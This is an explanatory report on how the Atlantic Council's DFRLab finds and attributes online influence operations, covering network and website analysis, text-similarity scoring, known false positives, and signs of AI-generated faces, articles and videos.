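# How the Atlantic Council's DFRLab investigates influence operations and attributes them to states

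## What DFRLab investigates and what it has to prove

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) is a research unit of the Atlantic Council, a think tank on international affairs in Washington, D.C. Its staff look for covert attempts to sway public opinion online, often around elections, and publish what they find with the evidence. The Atlantic Council set up the lab in 2016 and says the lab has carried out more than 1,000 investigations since.

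Menn's 2018 Reuters article, *U.S. think tank's tiny lab helps Facebook battle fake social media*, reports that the team first drew notice by using geotagged selfies to show that Russian soldiers were in Ukraine. When Menn visited, the Washington staff of four shared an office twelve feet square. The lab has since grown to over three dozen staff in seventeen countries, according to the Atlantic Council's profile *Graham Brookie*, while Tech Policy Press' undated profile, also titled *Graham Brookie*, lists more than 50 experts on six continents. Brookie, a former National Security Council adviser, is the lab's senior director and runs the Council's five technology programs, including DFRLab. Emerson Brooking, the director of strategy, oversees the work on foreign manipulation, according to DFRLab's profile *Emerson T. Brooking*.

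Much of DFRLab's work involves people outside the lab. Its Digital Sherlocks program trains other investigators, and the Council says the lab's training and networking have reached over 4,000 people in more than 150 countries. The lab's 2026 publications page lists reports on Armenia's June election, several of them written with Armenian journalists and outside analysts, and others on Storm-1516, Microsoft's name for a Russian operation that spreads fabricated stories. Newsroom America lists a December 7, 2026 launch for DFRLab's report on how Beijing builds influence abroad. Some reports carry only the lab's name, sometimes because their authors wish to stay anonymous. The work can expose staff to pressure. In October 2024, two days before Georgia's parliamentary election, finance ministry investigators raided the homes of two DFRLab staff in the country.

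### The basic terms

DFRLab conducts open-source investigations, which use material anyone can lawfully obtain, such as posts, archived web pages and domain records. It investigates influence operations, which are organized efforts to sway an audience while hiding the source. A foreign ministry that argues its case under its own name may be spreading propaganda, but it is not running an influence operation in this sense, because its audience knows who is speaking. Attribution means naming who is responsible for an operation and stating how confident one is. DFRLab has its own 18-point checklist, the Attribution Score, for judging how reliable a public claim of foreign interference is.

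"Coordinated inauthentic behavior" began as a rule that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, used to decide what to remove from its own platforms. Meta's threat report for the second half of 2026 describes it as "coordinated networks of Meta assets working together to mislead people using false identities", where assets are accounts, pages and groups (Meta, 2026). The formal rule, in Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, is narrower and covers "particularly sophisticated" deception in which false identities are central and the operators "use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic". The content of the posts doesn't matter. For example, one network that Meta removed in 2026, and traced to the Russian state-linked organization ANO Dialog, had promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about a Kremlin envoy.

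The main criticism of the term is that researchers turned a company's enforcement rule into a research category, and that its boundaries are unclear. Meta's change log supports this criticism. An early version of the definition required only that multiple assets work in concert, with fake accounts at the center. A later version added that operators must "primarily seek to manipulate public debate", a condition Meta has since deleted. A network could therefore fall outside the definition one year and inside it the next without changing its behavior.

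The line between this rule and related rules is no clearer. In 2026 Meta used its fraud policy to remove more than 500,000 accounts and pages that were run from a small number of devices and had coded tracking strings in their posts. The network's purpose was gift-card fraud, but it looks coordinated and inauthentic in any ordinary sense. Meta also applies its rule with records that outsiders cannot see, so a researcher who uses the same label for a network Meta has not judged is applying the test without some of the data it was designed for.

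Some researchers treat "coordinated inauthentic behavior" as a general description and apply it to other platforms. *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, applies it to networks on X. Others prefer "foreign information manipulation and interference", the term used in a January 2026 report listed in DFRLab's *Latest Research*. That term does not depend on any platform's rules, but because it includes "foreign", an investigator needs some idea of where the operators are before using it.

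In the Carnegie Endowment collection *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators*, by Smith, Bateman and Jackson (2022), contributors Eneken Tikk and Mika Kerttunen more modestly recommend that investigators define their terms and use them consistently. DFRLab still uses the older phrase, as in an October 2026 headline that refers to "coordinated inauthentic networks". These are accounts, pages or sites that work together while misleading people about who they are. This definition doesn't specify how much similarity counts as working together.

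### Four questions

We can sort the claims in an investigation of this kind by which of four questions they answer, each needing stronger evidence than the one before. This report uses that order to explain the subject, but it is not DFRLab's own scheme.

1. Is this account or site what it claims to be?
2. Do several of them act together?
3. Does one operator run them?
4. Who is that operator, and does a state direct or pay it?

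Answering one question does not settle the next, as an invented case shows. Suppose a Facebook page called Harbor Neighbors, supposedly run by residents of a small port, campaigns against a planned naval base. Its organizer's portrait comes from a photographer's website. The page is therefore not quite what it claims to be, but a nervous local with a real grievance might also have used someone else's photo.

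Eleven more pages then appear, posting the same paragraphs within minutes of each other. They are acting together, as members of any campaign group do when they paste from a shared document. An investigator then finds that all twelve pages link to websites that share one advertising account. That points to a common operator, meaning one person or group that appears to run all the pages, even if no one can name it. Company records lead to a marketing firm in the capital. Its clients include a foreign embassy and a fishing company that would lose its berths to the base. Nothing found so far shows whether either of these two clients paid for the pages.

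Real cases stop at the same point. Meta traced one network in 2026 to individuals in Israel and judged it an influence-for-hire business, probably serving several separate clients. It traced another, run from France and Spain, to freelancers "likely working on behalf of Russian individuals", which falls short of naming the Russian state. Meta's "Foreign Interference" label can mislead because its policy defines the term by location, meaning that the operators are in a different country from the audience. Meta has removed its separate category for operations attributable to a government. A "foreign interference" takedown is therefore not enough, by itself, to answer the fourth question.

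Mistakes at any of the four steps do harm. A false positive, where a genuine account, site or image is wrongly judged fake, coordinated or AI-generated, can lead a platform to silence a real person. Smith and colleagues add that a wrong attribution to a foreign state could lead governments to impose sanctions on mistaken grounds, and that a wrong accusation before a vote could shift the debate. They also report that a third of respondents to a 2020 survey of the field named the lack of shared standards as an important concern.

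### Where the evidence comes from

Most of DFRLab's material is public, such as posts, profile details and archived copies of pages that have since disappeared. Under a partnership that began in May 2018, Facebook also for a time showed the lab networks it was about to remove. Harbath (2018), in *Announcing New Election Partnership With the Atlantic Council*, wrote for Facebook that the lab would give the company's teams real-time updates on emerging threats and add to the "eyes and ears" watching for abuse.

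The first shared takedown came that July. Facebook (2018) removed eight pages, 17 profiles and seven Instagram accounts aimed at Americans. It had shown DFRLab the eight pages 24 hours earlier but shared none of the platform data behind its decision. Platform data are records only the platform holds, such as login addresses and payment details.

DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* report on the case acknowledges the limits of the public evidence. One page, @resisterz, left out "the" and "a" and confused singular and plural verbs, errors typical of Russian speakers and of earlier Russian troll accounts. It was also the main organizer of a march against a far-right rally in Washington, alongside co-hosts whom nobody suspected of being fake. The lab found less evidence on other pages. @theancestralwisdom had seven followers, and its one long post was largely copied from a website about ancient aliens.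 @mindfulbeingz posted mostly about health and spirituality, and the lab could not tell from its posts why Facebook had singled it out. Its behavior fitted an operation building an audience before turning political, the lab wrote, but was "equally consistent with a genuine account". The lab therefore could not determine whether that page was fake without relying on Facebook.

Facebook shared information with DFRLab twice more that autumn. In October, it shared ten pages and 14 Instagram accounts 12 hours before removing them, according to DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* report on an Iranian network. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* (2018) report on the midterm takedown says that in November Facebook sent the names of Instagram accounts before an announcement covering 99 of them. Euronews (2018) reported that the lab also gained access to deleted posts that Facebook had not released publicly.

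Facebook had its own reasons for the arrangement. Menn observed that it let the company keep its distance from sensitive pronouncements about governments. Alex Stamos, then Facebook's security chief, told reporters that companies lack the information to connect an adversary's apparent motives with a state's political goals. Facebook had the login records but declined to say who was behind the July network, while DFRLab went on to conclude without them that a successor to the 2016 Russian operation was "most probably" running it, TIME reported. The lab had compared the pages with known Russian ones. The resemblance is real evidence, but a capable imitator could produce some of it.

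The partnership also raised a question about the lab's independence. Facebook donated to the lab in the month the partnership began, and it chose what to share and when. Outside researchers generally do not learn how a platform discovered a network, as a Tech Policy Press article points out, and a sample chosen by the platform cannot show what the platform missed. Not every case began with Facebook, since DFRLab's *Takedown* series includes a Russia-based Facebook network that the lab itself uncovered in 2022. As of spring 2024, the latest entry in the series was from November 2022. It is unclear whether Meta still gives the lab advance notice.

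After takedowns, Meta still posts technical indicators from the removed networks on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), it also keeps an archive of the networks' formerly public content for researchers it considers qualified.

To find networks, investigators depend on tools that search many posts at once. Some are commercial monitoring services, and Menn described the DFRLab team sorting posts for patterns with "its own software and other tools". CrowdTangle, a Meta-owned service, was the important tool for Facebook. It let journalists and researchers search posts from public pages and groups and chart the reactions to them. In the July 2018 report, DFRLab used it to show that a single @resisterz post drew hundreds of thousands more engagements than the page's other posts. DFRLab was still tagging work with the tool's name on July 9, 2024, when it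 published a study of how Kenya's tax protests spread online. Meta closed CrowdTangle the following month.

Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, does not obviously hold less data. Meta's *Research tools and datasets* promises comprehensive access to the full public archive of Facebook and Instagram. The new limits are mainly on who can use the data and what they can do with it. Researchers have to apply, and Meta's *Research tools documentation* says they can query the archive with their own code only inside Meta's secure environment or an approved "cleanroom". Meta's *Other research tools and data catalogue* says that cleanrooms strictly control what goes in and out. These rules are awkward for DFRLab, because its typical report connects Facebook posts to Telegram channels and domain records, and its co-authors may work for a small newsroom in Yerevan.

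X has become harder to study as well. In October 2018 the company, then called Twitter, opened what X describes as the industry's first archive of suspected foreign information operations. The archive made large studies possible, such as the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's analysis of 3.6 million tweets from 940 accounts that Twitter had linked to the Chinese state. But the archive covers only networks the company has already identified. Researchers looked for new ones by collecting posts in bulk through Twitter's programming interface, and the company ended free access for that purpose in 2023.

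These restrictions affect the second question most. Ten accounts posting the same sentence may look suspicious, but a wider search could show that four thousand ordinary users posted it too, and an investigator who cannot run that search may never find out. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act partly remedies this by requiring large platforms to give vetted researchers access to certain data. However, the research has to concern systemic risks in the EU, and much of DFRLab's work in 2026 concerned an election in Armenia, which is outside the EU.

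## Evidence from accounts, networks and websites

### From one account to a network

An investigation usually starts with a single account or site, often after a tip from a user or a platform. Ben Nimmo's handbook chapter for journalists, *Network analysis and attribution*, explains how to find the rest of the operation from there. Nimmo has investigated influence operations for DFRLab and the analysis firm Graphika.

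The investigator first records an account's visible details, which are its creation date, name, handle, biography and followers. For a website, the record includes registration details and any tracking code. The investigator then describes how the account behaves and what it posts, and searches for the same traits elsewhere. Rare traits work best for this search. Nimmo gives the example of an article about the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, which a suspected Russian intelligence operation misspelled as "Solsbury". A search for the misspelling returned far fewer results than a search for the correct name, and more of them were useful.

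A pattern of behavior can also link accounts to a known campaign. The Russian campaign Secondary Infektion used hundreds of blogging accounts that had almost no biographical details, posted one article on the day they were created and never posted again. When anonymous accounts circulated leaked US-UK trade documents before Britain's December 2019 election, Graphika and Reuters matched them to this pattern, and Reddit confirmed the match.

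Shared content is much weaker evidence. People running operations want genuine users to repeat their material, and many do, so Nimmo advises against adding an account to a network only because it shared the same content. He also recommends giving every account its own confidence rating, with reasons. These ratings matter more the further the search goes. Suppose each new account has a 90 percent chance of belonging to the operation if the account that led to it does. Three steps from the starting point, the chance falls to 73 percent.

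### The accounts that targeted Armenia

DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections*, published in July 2026 with the Armenian outlet CivilNet, covers 45 Storm-1516 campaigns. Each campaign spread a fabricated story, such as the claim that Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan had agreed to take in 250,000 refugees. The researchers collected over 1,650 original posts on X from June 2025 to June 2026.

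To look for a network, researchers graphed more than 450 accounts. The graph links two accounts if both posted in the same campaign, and the published version keeps only pairs that shared at least five campaigns. It shows a distinct cluster, and researchers had already seen many of the accounts in it posting about other countries' elections.

Very active accounts can easily reach the threshold of five shared campaigns by chance. The most active, @DangerousThinkg, posted in 26 of the 45 campaigns. A second account that posted in 12 campaigns, chosen independently of the first, would share about seven with it on average (26 × 12 ÷ 45). The graph is therefore good evidence that certain accounts keep taking part in these campaigns, but weaker evidence that any particular pair works together.

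DFRLab also found that @DangerousThinkg had published more than 373,000 posts since its creation in May 2023, an average of over 325 a day. A person awake for 16 hours a day would have to post about every three minutes for three years to match that. The lab called this highly suspicious and inferred that the operator may be using some automation. However, a very dedicated person could come closer to this rate than the total suggests, because the account mainly shares what others write. Retweets, which take a couple of clicks, made up 93.9 percent of its 2026 posts.

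Automation is also different from coordination. Giglietto, Marino and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated sharing behaviour detection and disinformation campaign modelling methods*, warn investigators not to equate the two, because people can coordinate a deceptive campaign entirely by hand. One person can also automate an account without working with anyone else.

DFRLab assesses with moderate confidence that some accounts may have been paid to promote the stories. The evidence includes an unconfirmed screenshot of someone offering a French user €100 to post a video about Pashinyan. VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, had separately reported that Storm-1516's operators paid accounts directly. At least seven accounts in the Armenian data came from a group of commercial marketing accounts that Clemson University researchers had found amplifying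 Storm-1516 stories before Hungary's 2026 election. If these accounts were for hire, they may have many different owners, and the cluster would reflect a shared customer rather than a common operator.

### Comparing the wording of posts

The researchers next tested whether accounts were posting variations on the same text. Their script counted each word and each pair of consecutive words in a post, and multiplied the count by a weight that is larger for rarer terms:

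weight = log (total posts ÷ posts containing the term)

A word that occurs in every post gets a weight of log 1, which is zero, so it has no effect on the result. A phrase found in only a few posts counts heavily. Each post then becomes a list of numbers, one for each term, and the script compares two lists by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (sum of the products of matching numbers) ÷ (length of list A × length of list B)

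The length of a list here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Scores range from 0 for posts with no terms in common to 1 for identical posts. DFRLab considered scores above 0.75 high and treated them as a sign of coordinated posting from a template.

An invented example with three terms shows how this works:

| | "secret handover" | "villages" | "border" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
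| Post B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Post C | 0 | 1 | 2 |

For posts A and B, the products add up to 4 + 1 + 0 = 5. The lengths are √6 and √5, so the similarity is 5 ÷ √30, or 0.91. For posts A and C, the products add up to 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, which gives a similarity of 0.55. All three posts are about the same border story, but only A and B share the distinctive phrase and pass the threshold.

In the real data, six accounts posted near-identical messages in eight to twelve campaigns and were among the best-connected accounts on the graph. Two of them, @TFMDMIA and @DangerousThinkg, matched word for word in only two cases. DFRLab took this as a sign that the posting was coordinated but not automated. The conclusion that it was not automated is doubtful, because a language model can reword a message automatically.

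The researchers acknowledge two weaknesses in the comparison. They used machine translation for 56 of the 529 messages, which may have raised the scores slightly because translation software tends to turn varied phrasing into the same common English. Also, people who write about the same event, such as journalists covering an election, can use the same names and terms without coordinating, so a high score doesn't prove that accounts are working together. The researchers tried to limit this second problem by setting a high threshold and comparing posts only within each campaign, but they say the score cannot fully separate a shared topic from coordination.

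How much the weighting helps with this depends on what "total posts" means, which DFRLab doesn't specify. For example, one campaign accused Pashinyan's government of building mosques. If the script counted only posts from that campaign, "mosque" would appear in nearly all of them and have almost no weight. If it counted posts from all 45 campaigns, "mosque" would be rare and have a high weight, so any two posts about the story would look more alike.

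### Signals that connect websites

Building dozens of websites by hand is expensive, so operators reuse templates, code, hosting and registration details. The Armenia study sorts the signals left by this reuse into three tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The same tracking code, author account, email address or Gravatar profile (an avatar tied to an email address) | Can link sites, and is hard to explain as coincidence |
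| Supporting | The same IP address, design theme, page structure or images | Can link sites, preferably in combination |
| Context | The same hosting company, popular plugins or server software | Can reinforce a link but never create one |

DFRLab's *How Russian content sought to influence Armenia's electoral information space* found strong signals connecting pro-Russian Armenian news sites that present themselves as independent of each other. Five sites carried the same Google AdSense number, so one account holder collects the advertising revenue from all five. Nine sites had counters from the Russian analytics service Yandex Metrica with numbers that fell within a range of 182. Yandex issues these numbers in sequence and serves millions of sites, so someone probably registered all nine in one session or within a very short period.

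In the same investigation, DFRLab found that one Armenian web studio had built 18 of the sites, but noted that a developer could have unrelated clients. The same caution should apply to the Yandex counters, since a studio might register several clients' counters in one afternoon. The advertising account is harder to explain innocently because the money goes to one recipient. The lab gave no weight to an IP address shared by two other sites because it belonged to Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many unrelated customers.

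### Two groups of linked sites

The Storm-1516 study found no such codes on its first group of websites, which had names like Daily Armenia and Toronto Journal. DFRLab linked ten of these sites, from a starting number it gives as 12 in one passage and 13 in another. No two sites shared a tracking code, IP address or security certificate.

The main link between the sites was how they were built. Nearly all used Fox, a commercial theme for the publishing software WordPress. The researchers also compared how elements were arranged on each site's pages and scored the similarity from 0 to 100, a scale on which unrelated sites typically score below 50. The site armeniadaily.am scored 86.2 against dailyarmenia.am and 88.3 against torontojournal.ca, which was aimed at a different country.

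DFRLab attributed these high scores to the sites' shared theme, plugins and settings. But anyone can buy the theme, Fox, so two sites built by strangers might also score well above 50. A stricter test would compare the ten sites with unrelated sites that also use Fox.

DFRLab concludes that the same people very likely built and operated a set of the sites. The evidence is strongest for armeniadaily.am and dailyarmenia.am, which had the same registered author and both relaunched in October 2025. Both addresses once belonged to Armenian companies, one in news and the other in travel, and the news company confirmed that it had no connection with its old address after February 2019. Stray Russian words in Armenian articles connect this pair to a third site. DFRLab's conclusion is convincing for the pair, but the evidence for the other sites supports a common builder better than a common operator.

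The evidence is much better for the second group, 18 Armenian-language sites. The researchers chose them at random from a list by the research company CheckFirst. Marinier and Châtelet (2026) had identified 56 Armenia-focused sites for the company in *Noise Without Effect*, starting from addresses in leaked data. Of the 37,370 articles on those sites, 94.9 percent were duplicates.

Images on all 18 sites had short, random-looking names such as nTCCV1Y.jpg, made from an unusual set of letters and digits. On every site, at least 91 percent of the generated names followed this pattern. DFRLab could not reproduce it with any publicly available naming tool it tried. The pattern also did not appear on any of the 43 other Armenian news sites, mainstream and pro-Russian, that served as a control group. A few percent of ordinary outlets could still name their images this way, but even then the chance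 of finding the pattern on all 18 sites would be negligible.

The sites also had 476 identical image files of at least ten kilobytes in common, usually under a different name on each site. Copying from a common source could explain the identical files, but it doesn't easily explain what happened on May 13, 2026, when the same image appeared on 15 of the sites within about 45 minutes, with an article accusing Pashinyan of "economic terrorism". Each copy had a name in a new format, and none of the sites used the old format again. Independent editors might pick up the same article on the same day, but they would not all change how they name their files.

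These findings also show why investigators should test several signals. The 18 sites used 16 different WordPress themes, so searching for a shared theme, which helped connect the first group, would have linked few of them. Technical and metadata links connected 16 of the sites, and the image names and files connected the other two to the group.

Some of the evidence is not fully independent of earlier research. DFRLab treats the IP address shared by six of the sites as a strong link, but Marinier and Châtelet had already reported that sites on their list shared addresses. DFRLab's sample came from that list, so finding shared addresses again adds little. The image names are more valuable because CheckFirst had not reported them.

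### The Turkish outlets

The third group, by contrast, consisted of established Turkish news outlets with real audiences and politics ranging from nationalist and Islamist to left-wing. More than half of the false stories in the study first appeared in these outlets. Accounts on X then cited them as "Turkish media reports", which made the stories look independently confirmed.

DFRLab ran the same tests on these outlets and found no common operator. They shared no tracking codes, and their page structures differed. Several apparent matches turned up, but each had an ordinary explanation. Three outlets had used the same IP address, but never all at the same time. Other shared addresses belonged to Cloudflare. Two outlets, one of them the Turkish edition of a state broadcaster, had published the same author, which the lab attributed to normal syndication.

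This negative result matters because a method that linked every set of sites would be useless. The researchers had reason to expect a connection, looked for one and reported finding none. It is an imperfect control, though, because long-established newspapers are likely to differ from each other more than new websites do, whoever runs them.

DFRLab still has to use judgment when it ranks signals such as shared authors. Among the 18 Armenian-language sites, it treated shared author names as evidence of a link because it could find no real journalists with those names, but in the Turkish case it set aside the shared author as a signal.

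The result also does not rule out that the Turkish outlets were involved, because an editor can accept a planted story by email, or for money, without leaving a trace in the website's code. DFRLab says only that it did not establish that the outlets knowingly took part.

The study says that the website analysis does not by itself attribute even the two linked groups of sites to Storm-1516 or to a named operator. This is because the researchers began with sites that they or others had already associated with Storm-1516, and then tested whether those sites were connected to each other. If CheckFirst had mistakenly listed 18 sites from another operation, the image names would have linked those sites to each other just as strongly.

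### When real people are flagged

This kind of reasoning led to a known mistake in March 2018, when DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar* (2018) examined @Ian56789, or "Ian56", one of the ten most retweeted accounts on the Skripal poisoning over two days that month. Its profile picture showed the model David Gandy. The account claimed to have voted in the 2012 US election but also to be British, and it consistently promoted Russian government positions.

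The lab said it was unclear whether the account was just a pro-Kremlin troll or part of something more organized, such as the "troll factory" in St. Petersburg. It leaned toward the second explanation because of a February 2015 blog post suggesting that the CIA may have killed the Russian opposition politician Boris Nemtsov. The troll factory had orders to blame anyone but the Kremlin for his death.

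British newspapers were less careful. They cited "government analysis" and described the account as a Russian bot, according to Channel 4's *How Twitter users were wrongly labelled as Russian bots*. In April, a British man who said he ran the account appeared on Sky News. DFRLab then added an update saying that the account appeared to be pro-Kremlin rather than directly run by a Kremlin operation. Nimmo, then at the lab, told VOA's *Disinfo News* that the account belonged to a troll, not to a troll factory as he had suspected.

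The lab was right that the account's picture was not of its owner and that the biography was inconsistent. But it gave too much weight to the blog post, which someone who already distrusted the CIA could have written without orders. Nimmo later warned about this weakness of shared content as evidence in his handbook chapter.

In a second, much larger case, a DFRLab analyst sent Twitter a list in June 2021 of about 40,000 accounts that the lab suspected belonged to paid employees or volunteers of India's governing party, the BJP. Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of trust and safety, replied that he had checked a number of the accounts and "virtually all appear to be real people". The list became public in March 2023 through the Twitter Files' *New Knowledge, the Global Engagement Center, and State-Sponsored Blacklists*, a thread by the journalist Matt Taibbi that drew on internal company documents.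 Taibbi reported that the list was full of ordinary Americans, and quoted several who said they had no connection to India.

DFRLab's director, Graham Brookie, told Taibbi that the lab had not published the list of accounts, the work of a former researcher, "because we lacked confidence in its findings". That does not explain why the lab sent the list to a company that could suspend the accounts.

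A list of supposed BJP workers that includes a Reagan Republican in Connecticut clearly contains false positives, but we can't calculate an error rate from this case. Taibbi is a harsh critic of this field, and he acknowledged that a third party had prepared the documents and might have left material out. The Washington Examiner's *Twitter resisted blacklist requests from outside group that got government funding* reported that Twitter reviewed the accounts and found them to be Americans, but Roth's email describes only a spot check, and real people can also work for a party.

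Error rates can be measured in academic tests on networks that platforms have already identified. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, used nine datasets of such networks, which also included ordinary accounts for comparison. They applied the same kind of weighting and cosine similarity as the Armenia study, but to the retweets, hashtags and links that accounts had in common rather than to the text of posts.

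They then estimated how similar two accounts would be by chance, given how active they were and how popular the items were. In data from a Cuban operation, two accounts that had each used ten hashtags would typically score about 0.2 by chance, and two that had each used 500 would score above 0.9. Two real pairs in this data both scored about 0.74. The less active pair would score that high by chance less than 1 percent of the time, and the more active pair more than 90 percent of the time. A fixed threshold would treat both pairs the same. These figures don't apply to DFRLab's 0.75 threshold for individual posts, but its graph has a similar problem, because the busiest accounts most easily appear connected.

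Even after correcting for activity and popularity, the best version of the method scored about 0.75 on average. The score is the probability that the method ranks a random account from an operation as more suspicious than a random ordinary account, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from nearly perfect on a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 on an Iranian one, where the method tended to rank ordinary accounts as more suspicious than the operation's accounts.

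Finding an unusually dense group of accounts is not enough to identify an operation either. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, tested detection methods on 26 known operations and almost always found such a group, whether or not it was the operation. When they combined all types of behavior, typically only 4 to 22 percent of the accounts one method flagged belonged to the operation, depending on how they modeled chance. The method did considerably better on some single behaviors, such as reposting the same post, but an investigator facing a new operation doesn't know in advance which behavior will reveal it.

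## Evidence that images, text, voice or video were made with AI

Traces of AI generation mainly help an investigator judge whether an account or site is what it claims to be. A profile face made by software, for example, isn't the account owner's. But people with nothing to hide also use generated pictures, and an operation can use only stolen photographs. Detection methods also go out of date quickly, because each new kind of generator produces different flaws.

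### GAN faces

The first AI-generated faces that investigators met in large numbers came from generative adversarial networks, or GANs. In a GAN, one neural network generates images and another tries to tell them from real photographs. The two train against each other until the generated images look convincing. From 2019, ThisPersonDoesNotExist.com showed visitors a new GAN face each time they refreshed the page. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2024) suggests that such faces appealed to operators because a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture, is less likely to expose them.

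In December 2019 Facebook removed over 900 accounts, pages and groups connected with The BL, a US-based media company. Facebook linked the network to the Epoch Media Group, but the publisher of the Epoch Times, the group's newspaper, denied any affiliation. DFRLab and Graphika had seen part of the network before the removal and analyzed it in *#OperationFFS* (Nimmo, Eib and colleagues, 2019). Dozens of the accounts used faces generated by GANs (generative adversarial networks), the first large-scale use the researchers knew of. GANs had trouble with backgrounds and with features that should match on both sides of a face, such as glasses and earrings. Good Morning America's *Facebook's latest takedown has a twist* reports errors in the glasses, earrings and backgrounds of the network's pictures. The portrait of a supposed "Mary Keen" also had a neckline that didn't make sense.

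Besides the faces, DFRLab (2019) also cited accounts created in batches a few minutes apart, an automatic posting tool, and groups in which every administrator was fake. These findings connected the accounts to each other, which the faces alone could not do because anyone could get such faces from the website.

The most efficient test for GAN faces relied on the position of the eyes. The photographs used to train the most popular face generator all had the facial features in nearly the same place, so its output did too. DFRLab overlaid 83 profile pictures from an Argentine network that Facebook removed in December 2020 and found that the eyes lined up (*Facebook removes inauthentic assets using AI-generated faces in Argentina*). It never found out who ran the network. Ricker and colleagues automated the alignment test but warn that it fails on cropped pictures.

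GAN faces were a useful signal partly because ordinary users rarely had them. Ricker and colleagues found them on 7,723 of nearly 15 million Twitter profiles in March 2023, or 0.052 percent. By contrast, Meta said that more than two-thirds of the influence operations it removed in one year used computer-generated profile pictures, according to LAist's *AI generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations*. The first figure is a share of accounts and the second a share of operations, but the gap is still very large. It has presumably narrowed as more people make AI pictures for fun or work, so a generated portrait is weaker evidence of deception today than in 2019. The eye test is now mostly of historical interest, because operators have moved to a different kind of generator.

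### Diffusion models and patterns across accounts

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in small steps, guided by a written prompt, until a picture emerges. The user can specify the clothes, the pose and the setting, and can try again if an earring comes out wrong. DFRLab uses "diffusion models" loosely for text-to-image tools such as Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion. To show how much control these tools give, the lab had Midjourney place the same person in front of the Statue of Liberty, the Eiffel Tower and the Pyramids. The glasses were symmetrical and the backgrounds coherent, so most of the older signs of AI generation were gone.

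DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns*, published in May 2025, lists flaws to look for in a single picture, including odd hands, misspelled words, irregular patterns in fabric, and skin and lighting that seem too perfect. Relying on skin and lighting is risky because real professional headshots also have retouched skin and studio lighting. The study's comparison of pictures across accounts is more useful.

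Before the COP28 climate summit in late 2023, a network on X promoted the summit's president, Sultan Al Jaber of the United Arab Emirates. Several of its accounts had portraits of women near landmarks, with the same composition and details, such as mugs or crowds. DFRLab suspected someone had reused a prompt. To test this, it gave several image generators the prompt "Image of a(n) [insert nationality] woman standing in front of a monument" and changed only the nationality. The images shared a theme, and the models tended to add a landmark from the woman's country, though the prompt didn't specify one.

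This shows that a reused prompt could have produced the portraits, but not that one did. The result also supports a more innocent explanation. If the models add national landmarks by default, two strangers who ask for a portrait of an Emirati woman may get similar pictures. The mugs are better evidence of a reused prompt than the landmarks, because a model is less likely to add them unprompted.

Operators sometimes leave more direct evidence, such as an AI tool's watermark. Fake Facebook accounts that promoted a pro-Russian party in Moldova had profile pictures with the DALL-E mark still in the corner. The mark shows which tool made the pictures but not who used it, because DALL-E is available to the public.

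The largest case in the study is a network that praised Israel's position and targeted politicians and users in the United States and Canada. More than 100 of its accounts on X had portraits made with diffusion models. Up close, some portraits showed malformed fingers or garbled text, and several men appeared on more than one account with slight differences. DFRLab guessed that the operators had used Midjourney, which can produce variations of one character.

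Midjourney also returns four images at a time. If an investigator finds three accounts with versions of the same face, the operator may have put the fourth on an account that nobody has noticed yet. DFRLab considered this a reasonable guess, and it gives the investigator a lead. But the operator may have discarded the fourth picture because of a flaw, such as a sixth finger, or may have run the prompt several times and used one picture from each batch. The three portraits may not even come from Midjourney, since the lab inferred the tool from the pictures themselves. An investigator could conclude very little from failing to find a fourth face. Finding one would support the guess, but the new account would still need other links to the network, such as a shared creation date.

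The portraits did not show who was responsible. Meta and OpenAI attributed the campaign to STOIC, an Israeli marketing firm, and the New York Times, Haaretz and the Israeli watchdog FakeReporter then revealed that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid for it. DFRLab also found another pro-Israel network that impersonated Americans and Canadians with very similar studio-style portraits. It found no connection between that network and STOIC, though an investigator who grouped accounts by the style of their pictures would have merged the two.

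### Leftover chatbot text

The best evidence that AI wrote a text is usually a mistake by the person who pasted it. In June 2024, just before France's snap parliamentary election, DFRLab downloaded every article from franceencolere.fr ("France in anger"), a site that posed as a news outlet. At least 237 articles contained an instruction to a language model. The usual instruction was to rewrite the article with a "conservative stance against the Macron administration" and in favor of working-class French citizens. Other articles, published after the first round of voting, opened with "Here is a short title for the article", as DFRLab's *Operation targets French snap elections using AI-generated content* (2024) reports.

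An instruction to give other people's reporting a political slant is much stronger evidence than a strange-looking face. It also shows the purpose of using AI, which a journalist might use simply to shorten an article. In some cases the instruction appeared next to an unaltered article from a newspaper such as La Croix, so readers could see what the operators had taken and how they had wanted to change it.

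Leftover prompts reveal AI use only in articles where the model's rewriting failed. DFRLab found 52 articles that cited major French newspapers, and 14 of them contained the prompt. It concluded that the model had apparently rewritten the other 38 successfully. That is plausible, but the only sign of AI in the 38 is that they were found with the 14, and a person could have edited some of the 38 by hand.

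The prompts also contain nothing about Russia. DFRLab linked the site to a suspected Russian operation mainly because most of the site's 5,486 articles were reposts from a defunct site that the security company Recorded Future had already connected to Russia. Recorded Future separately assigned franceencolere.fr to CopyCop, its name for a Russia-linked network that rewrites news with language models.

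### Synthetic presenters and voices

DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (March 2026) describes a network of 26 YouTube channels that published political news in English and Russian, mixing real events with invented ones. On January 2, for example, a channel called Expert News falsely reported that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv in Ukraine.

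Several signs suggested that the videos were made with AI. At least one channel had left a chatbot's suggestions for further edits in its video descriptions. Synthetic voices narrated most of the videos, five channels showed AI-generated presenters behind digital news desks, and some banners contained garbled lettering. The channels did not disclose any use of AI.

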